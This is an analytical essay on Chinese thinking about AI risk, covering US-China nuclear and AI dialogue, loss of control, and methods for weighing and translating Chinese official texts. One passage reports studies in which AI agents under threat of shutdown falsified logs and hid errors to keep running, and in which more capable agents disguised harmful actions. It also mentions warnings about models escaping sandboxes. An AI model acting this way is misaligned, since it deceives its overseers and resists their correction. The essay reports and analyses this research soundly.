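The Chinese government is also most consistent on this subject. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Chinese government repeated the principle of human control over weapons in its arms control white paper a year later. In September 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

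Sun Chenghao of CISS wants Britain, France and Russia to join the nuclear agreement, and would extend it to other strategic weapons. But Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and prefers that the two sides agree on red lines for particular steps. Such red lines are consistent with Qi's analysis, but they are much harder to verify than a promise about the decision to launch.

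Qi also proposes a hotline that the two sides would use during an incident to establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real or faked, and whether it is confined to one place or spreading. They would not have to settle who was to blame before sending a short standard message, which would give the time, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused the malfunction, any signs of forgery and what the sender has done to contain it.

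This is the most practical answer to Li Yan's two dangers, since it is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. Its weakness is that a government would have to admit a failure to its main rival during a crisis, and the rival would have to believe it. Regular exercises with harmless incidents might make both easier.

### Loss of control in the US-China dialogue

The collection appeared in June 2026, a month after Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. By then, CISS and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI. Xiao reports that experts in such talks discuss loss of control along with cyber threats, biological risks and terminology.

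Xiao, however, singles out AI-driven cyber-attacks and biological misuse for particular attention. Sun lists loss of control over advanced systems among the shared technical risks, along with the difficulty of interpreting models and their tendency to generate false information. Four of the five contributors had also written for CISS's March 2026 report on misuse by non-state groups. These scholars accept that AI could escape control, but they have written in much more detail about people who misuse it and armies that rely on it.

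This has a diplomatic reason. Two governments can agree to keep AI away from terrorists without disclosing anything about their own laboratories. But they could not deal with a system that resists correction unless each let the other learn something about its most advanced models, or at least accepted limits on building them.

Lu Chuanying, now at Tongji University, comes closest to the subject in an essay on AGI. Lu observes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, and contrasts an American path of building ever stronger models with a Chinese path of spreading computing power and applications through the economy. Lu credits the Chinese path with "stability and controllability". But a capable model that thousands of factories and offices use might be harder to withdraw than one in a single laboratory, and Lu doesn't discuss whether people could still correct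 it.

### Systems that resist all correction

AI scientists and lawyers write more plainly about loss of control than security scholars do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that today's safety methods may fail with superintelligence. Developers now train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and Zeng doubts that this will work on a system far more capable than its judges. Zeng hopes that such a system could develop moral intuition and empathy, but also wants countries to slow down a little and first build solid foundations for safety.

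The legal scholar Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a legal "safety valve". It would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or use of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The State Council could use this power while people were still in control, unlike a switch on a finished system. The power would depend on officials recognising the danger in time, and it would stop only laboratories in China.

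Chinese laboratories have produced some of the evidence such officials would need. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. When agents faced an apparent threat of shutdown, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents mostly cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learn to disguise what they do.

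The dilemmas were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. But hiding errors to avoid a shutdown is a form of resistance to correction, though a small and still manageable one. This behavior links the first claim to the third better than any argument about self-awareness, and it counts against CAICT's decision to treat the subject as distant. Concordia AI's own tests also count against that decision. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

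According to China Daily, a September 2026 article by state security minister Chen Yixin attributed the dangers of AI mainly to hostile forces, foreign spies, careless users and rival states. The newspaper's account mentions no machine acting against everyone's wishes. But the Cyberspace Administration, whose magazine printed the article, warned that same month about models escaping their sandboxes.

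Neither agency's warnings led Beijing to agree to slow AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the government dismissed the American proposals even as it described AI as a threat to China's stability. A country that fears falling behind has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the country ahead of it, although Zeng, writing in the Party's own newspaper seven months earlier, had recommended slowing down.

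## How far these texts reveal what the Chinese state thinks

Zeng Yi's call for a slowdown shows that an opinion can appear in the Party's main newspaper without being official policy. Foreign readers have to judge how much weight to give each text, usually while reading in translation and from a small sample that someone else chose.

### Who is speaking

The traditional way to infer the Chinese state's views is to study official media closely, noting who published what and in which words. Analysts first developed this method for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union and later applied it to China, according to the Hoover Institution's journal China Leadership Monitor. It suited a time when Chinese media were dull and uniform, which they no longer are.

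Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, holds that the authority of an official comment depends on the issuer's place in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide based on her work and that of Michael Swaine, another China scholar. Leaders' speeches and ministry statements carry great authority. So does a People's Daily editorial, because it represents the newspaper and therefore the Party's Central Committee. An article signed by a scholar or an ordinary Party member ranks lower because no committee produced or approved it. The nationalist tabloid Global Times also ranks low, although People's Daily owns it.

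Most scholarly writing on AI and national security has little authority by this test. Chen Yixin's articles in *Qiushi* have much more, since he runs a ministry and the journal is the Party's main outlet for theory. Zeng was speaking as a scientist, and Weng Chunlu was a doctoral student when he wrote about an AI Chernobyl.

Such texts are still useful. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted in the guide, says that less authoritative commentary reveals the limits of acceptable debate, and that a deleted article shows its author went too far. Weng's article is good evidence that a scholar at the Central Party School can write openly about losing control of AI, but not that officials agree with him.

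It also helps to know who asked for a text. Central Party bodies commissioned the 2022 study outline to instruct officials, while a journal invited Yang Mingjie's anniversary article. That article was likely to praise the doctrine whatever Yang thought.

Jointly written documents are harder to judge. The Cyberspace Administration guided version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, but Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements also list research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. A reader can't tell which of them wanted a particular risk included.

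Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the Framework is meant mainly for a Chinese audience, which makes it better evidence of what officials intend to do. Its official English translation and its reference to a diplomatic initiative could suggest a foreign audience. But the committee released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a week before the UN General Assembly met, and within months the first version had led to a plan for domestic standards.

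The Chinese state consists of many officials with different jobs. Kewalramani (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says that officials in ministries, provinces and localities interpret the security doctrine according to their own circumstances and aims. He adds that the concentration of power under Xi has made interpreting it politically risky. A text by the minister of state security is therefore mainly evidence of what that ministry thinks, and the Cyberspace Administration may see AI differently.

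### Old phrases and new ones

An author can easily repeat an official phrase without believing it, so the repetition reveals little about the author's views. In official texts, though, a small change to a familiar formula can be informative. A People's Daily study guide to Xi's thought from September 2021, which Kewalramani quotes, lists 18 security fields, including AI. AI was therefore on the official list at least seven months before Chen Wenqing's article of April 2022.

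Phrases can also move from experts up to leaders. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) traces one such phrase, that AI should be "always under human control", to ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry in September 2021. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023, and he repeated the idea in Shanghai in July 2026. This is a reason to read expert texts for hints of later policy, though it doesn't prove that the committee persuaded Xi.

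Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic debates about AI seem to have little influence on policy. Sheehan thinks senior Chinese scientists have more influence on policy than their American counterparts because they sit on the government's advisory bodies. Both could be right if scholars influence policy much more through committees than through articles.

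Analysts sometimes draw different conclusions from the same phrase. Sheehan writes that when Party leaders called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, the context for years suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats the slogan in an April 2025 essay by Chen Yixin as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The slogan alone doesn't show which reading is right, and the rest of Chen's essay offers some support for each. Chen complains that advanced countries are maliciously blocking latecomers, which fits Sheehan's reading, and warns that AI could reshape civilisation, which fits Concordia AI's a little better.

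### One sentence, two translations

In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked four questions about AI. People's Daily (2026) printed the second as 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ Word for word, this means "when algorithms take part in decisions, how is *anquan* to be ensured?"

The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), includes the question "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The language model Claude produced another translation, which the China newsletter Sinocism edited and published as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). That version translates the question as "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

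Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Someone who reads "security" will probably think of an intruder reordering the queue, and will want better passwords and fewer people with access. Someone who reads "safety" will think of the algorithm missing a heart attack without any tampering, and will want more testing before the hospital relies on it.

Both "safety" and "security" are acceptable translations here. The context slightly favours "safety", since Xi's other questions are about ethics, unequal access and living with thinking machines, and none involves an attacker. But later, under a heading officially translated as "secure and controllable", he asks in one sentence for both measures against malicious use and human control. The official translators also used "safety and security" and "safe, secure and controllable" elsewhere in the speech.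 The number of times "safety" appears in English versions of Xi's remarks therefore depends partly on the translators' word choices.

An official translation shows how Beijing was content for foreigners to understand a sentence, but it doesn't settle what the sentence means to Chinese officials, who read the original. Official practice is also inconsistent, since the English version of the Third Plenum's 2024 decision used "safety" for AI.

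Sheehan tries to work out what the plenum line means from its position. The line appears in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological risks, while AI-generated content is covered elsewhere. He concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, not content. The method is sensible and much better than relying on the dictionary. But the line comes immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so reading it as a call to protect AI from hackers would fit its position almost as well.

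Sheehan, Concordia AI and the translation newsletter ChinAI (in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*) write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. The slash is clumsy, but it shows readers that picking one English word would mean making a choice the Chinese author didn't make.

### What foreign readers don't see

Most foreign readers depend on a few organisations that choose which Chinese texts to translate or summarise. Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China #1* that its newsletter would focus on extreme risks from the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) excludes autonomous weapons and the protection of AI systems from theft and data breaches. This focus is reasonable for a specialist organisation, but someone who read only Concordia AI's work might think Chinese security writers worry more about losing control of AI than about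 ideology. ChinAI lets its readers vote on what to translate, so its selection partly reflects what interests them.

Machine translation makes it easier to read more widely, but readers can still easily miss articles that no newsletter has mentioned.

Outsiders can read only the abstracts of many journal articles, including Feng Shuai and Lu Chuanying's 2018 article. The abstracts tend to list dangers and remedies but leave out the evidence, the qualifications and any sense of proportion.

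The most important texts may never be published. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out that Xi gave his richest earlier speeches on AI at Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries. Outsiders learned of CICIR's internal 2020 report only because the press obtained it. China Heritage's *China Watching* describes increasingly harsh limits on openly available information under Xi.

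The absence of a risk from a published text is weak evidence of what the Chinese state thinks about it. The December 2024 essay from CICIR contained no explicit scenario in which humans lose control of AI, but its author's colleagues may have described one in a report to the leadership. They may equally have told the leadership that the danger was exaggerated.

### How outside analysts read the evidence

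Brookings, an American think tank, warns against reading Chinese statements in isolation and against research that finds that all Chinese voices agree. Foreign analysts also disagree with one another, partly because some rely on policy documents and others on binding rules, private conversations or the AI models themselves.

Sheehan, Singer and Concordia AI see growing concern about catastrophe, relying mainly on what officials and their advisers publish. Sheehan's evidence begins with Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI. In 2021, Gao and his co-authors argued in a paper that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Senior scientists then signed international warnings, and extreme risks appeared in the Framework. Concordia AI adds that Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven top leaders, told the Davos forum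 in January 2025 that unchecked competition in AI was a likely but neglected danger.

Sheehan acknowledges that some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, including fear of being excluded from international rule-making. After the Third Plenum, a People's Daily opinion piece called for research on "frontier safety technology", but the official explainer, which should count for more by Miller's test, mentioned only jobs, privacy and international norms.

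In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign customers and governments that they share those groups' concerns. Leaders with this motive would give similar speeches even if they did not have the same worry.

If warnings continue without new obligations, that would be evidence against the view that concern is growing. In 2024, Sheehan proposed watching whether China created or strengthened institutions that test advanced models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on the World AI Conference, Paul Triolo describes a growing network of such institutions. But he finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of them, can legally require a company to hand over a model before release.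 China has therefore only partly met Sheehan's criterion.

**Information control.** China Media Project disputes the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It cites the censorship requirements in the March 2025 standard and notes that ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI industry's safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to that standard. It infers that the companies probably understood "safety" in the pledge in the same political way.

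Concordia AI found that a detailed safety report from Alibaba and a state standards institute was mostly about complying with Chinese rules and didn't discuss catastrophic risks. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the human rights organisation HRIC, cites research showing that political requirements have become increasingly common in China's technical standards for generative AI.

However, a government can censor chatbots and also fear losing control of them. A company may help write a censorship standard because it has little choice, so its participation doesn't reveal how its engineers regard other dangers. China Media Project's information-control reading would be hard to defend if regulators blocked a politically obedient model because it could escape a test environment or help make a weapon. The reading will look stronger if the mandatory standard for AI agents, on which work began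 in July 2026, consists mainly of content rules.

Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society report, relies on conversations in Shanghai, in which unnamed contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He thinks diplomatic proposals about loss of control over AI are unlikely to win support, and sees more promise in cooperation against people who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

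Conversations can reveal priorities that officials wouldn't publish, but readers can't check who the contacts were or what they wanted. Graylin reports that the people he met asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions lists, and several argued that a shortage of chips makes AI less safe. They had reasons to be selective in what they told an American visitor.

In September the Cyberspace Administration warned about models escaping their test environments, which weakens Graylin's account of what regulators care about. His narrower forecast could still prove right, because a regulator can worry about a danger at home without wanting to negotiate over it. A Chinese offer to test models jointly for loss of control would count against the forecast.

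This is one contributor's view, not the Asia Society's. In the same report, Triolo calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, a third contributor, thinks Xi's distinction between kinds of AI risk overlaps with Western concerns about control and misuse.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks mostly at what models from seven Chinese developers do. It argues that the Party treats these models as tools of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. It cites the models' growing ideological agreement with the Party. It also cites an American government test in which agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

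The ideological evidence supports the argument quite well, but the test result doesn't. An agent that obeys anyone's malicious instructions also endangers its Chinese users and is hardly a reliable instrument of the Party. CNAS claims in its executive summary that the Party erases the boundary between the state and the private sector, and it supports this with two of its own earlier reports, neither of which is recent.

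Evidence that companies act against the Party's wishes would count against this reading, as would evidence that officials restrain AI even when this reduces China's power. Graylin offers a little evidence about companies. He reports that firms planning to expand abroad often resist when governments seek a share in them, because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets. But he also says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. CNAS could answer that the Party doesn't need to direct every company, since foreign dependence on Chinese models gives it influence anyway. That answer is plausible, but it makes the argument much harder to test, because the argument would then be consistent with companies either obeying the Party or acting independently.

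### Judging a newly translated article

A reader can combine these checks into five steps, illustrated here with an essay on AI and national security by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, published on 5 February 2025 and summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter.

1. **Find out who wrote it, where and for whom.** Lu is an international relations scholar who has taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks. The essay appeared under his own name in *People's Tribune*, a journal that People's Daily manages. It is an acceptable opinion in a Party outlet, with much less authority than an editorial.
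2. **Go back to the Chinese for the words that matter.** Concordia AI writes that Lu discusses "safety defects in the technology", misuse, and society's weak ability to respond. A reader should check where he uses *anquan*. "Safety" seems right for the first item, because a defect needs no attacker.
3. **Set aside the official phrases and see what is left.** Lu argues that national security planning must include existential risks, and that China should have an institution to coordinate AI safety, perhaps modelled on the American AI Safety Institute. Neither was a stock official phrase at the time, so these passages reveal more about his views than another call for "controllable" AI would.
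4. **Ask why this text reached you.** Concordia AI looks for extreme risks, and it says the essay covers a broad range of topics. The full text would show whether existential risk is Lu's main subject or takes up a few paragraphs.
5. **Compare it with what officials did before and after.** Sheehan reported rumours throughout 2024 that influential people were pressing for a Chinese safety institute. About a week after Lu's essay appeared, China presented a network of safety organisations at a summit in Paris. The timing is too close for the essay to have caused this, so Lu was probably joining a debate already under way. On existential risk, the nearest official match is Xi's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control", which Arcesati describes as his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular.

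Lu's essay is fairly good evidence that people close to policy were discussing a safety institution in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership shared his fear of existential risk, because Xi made his remark 17 months later and didn't say how bad a loss of control could be.
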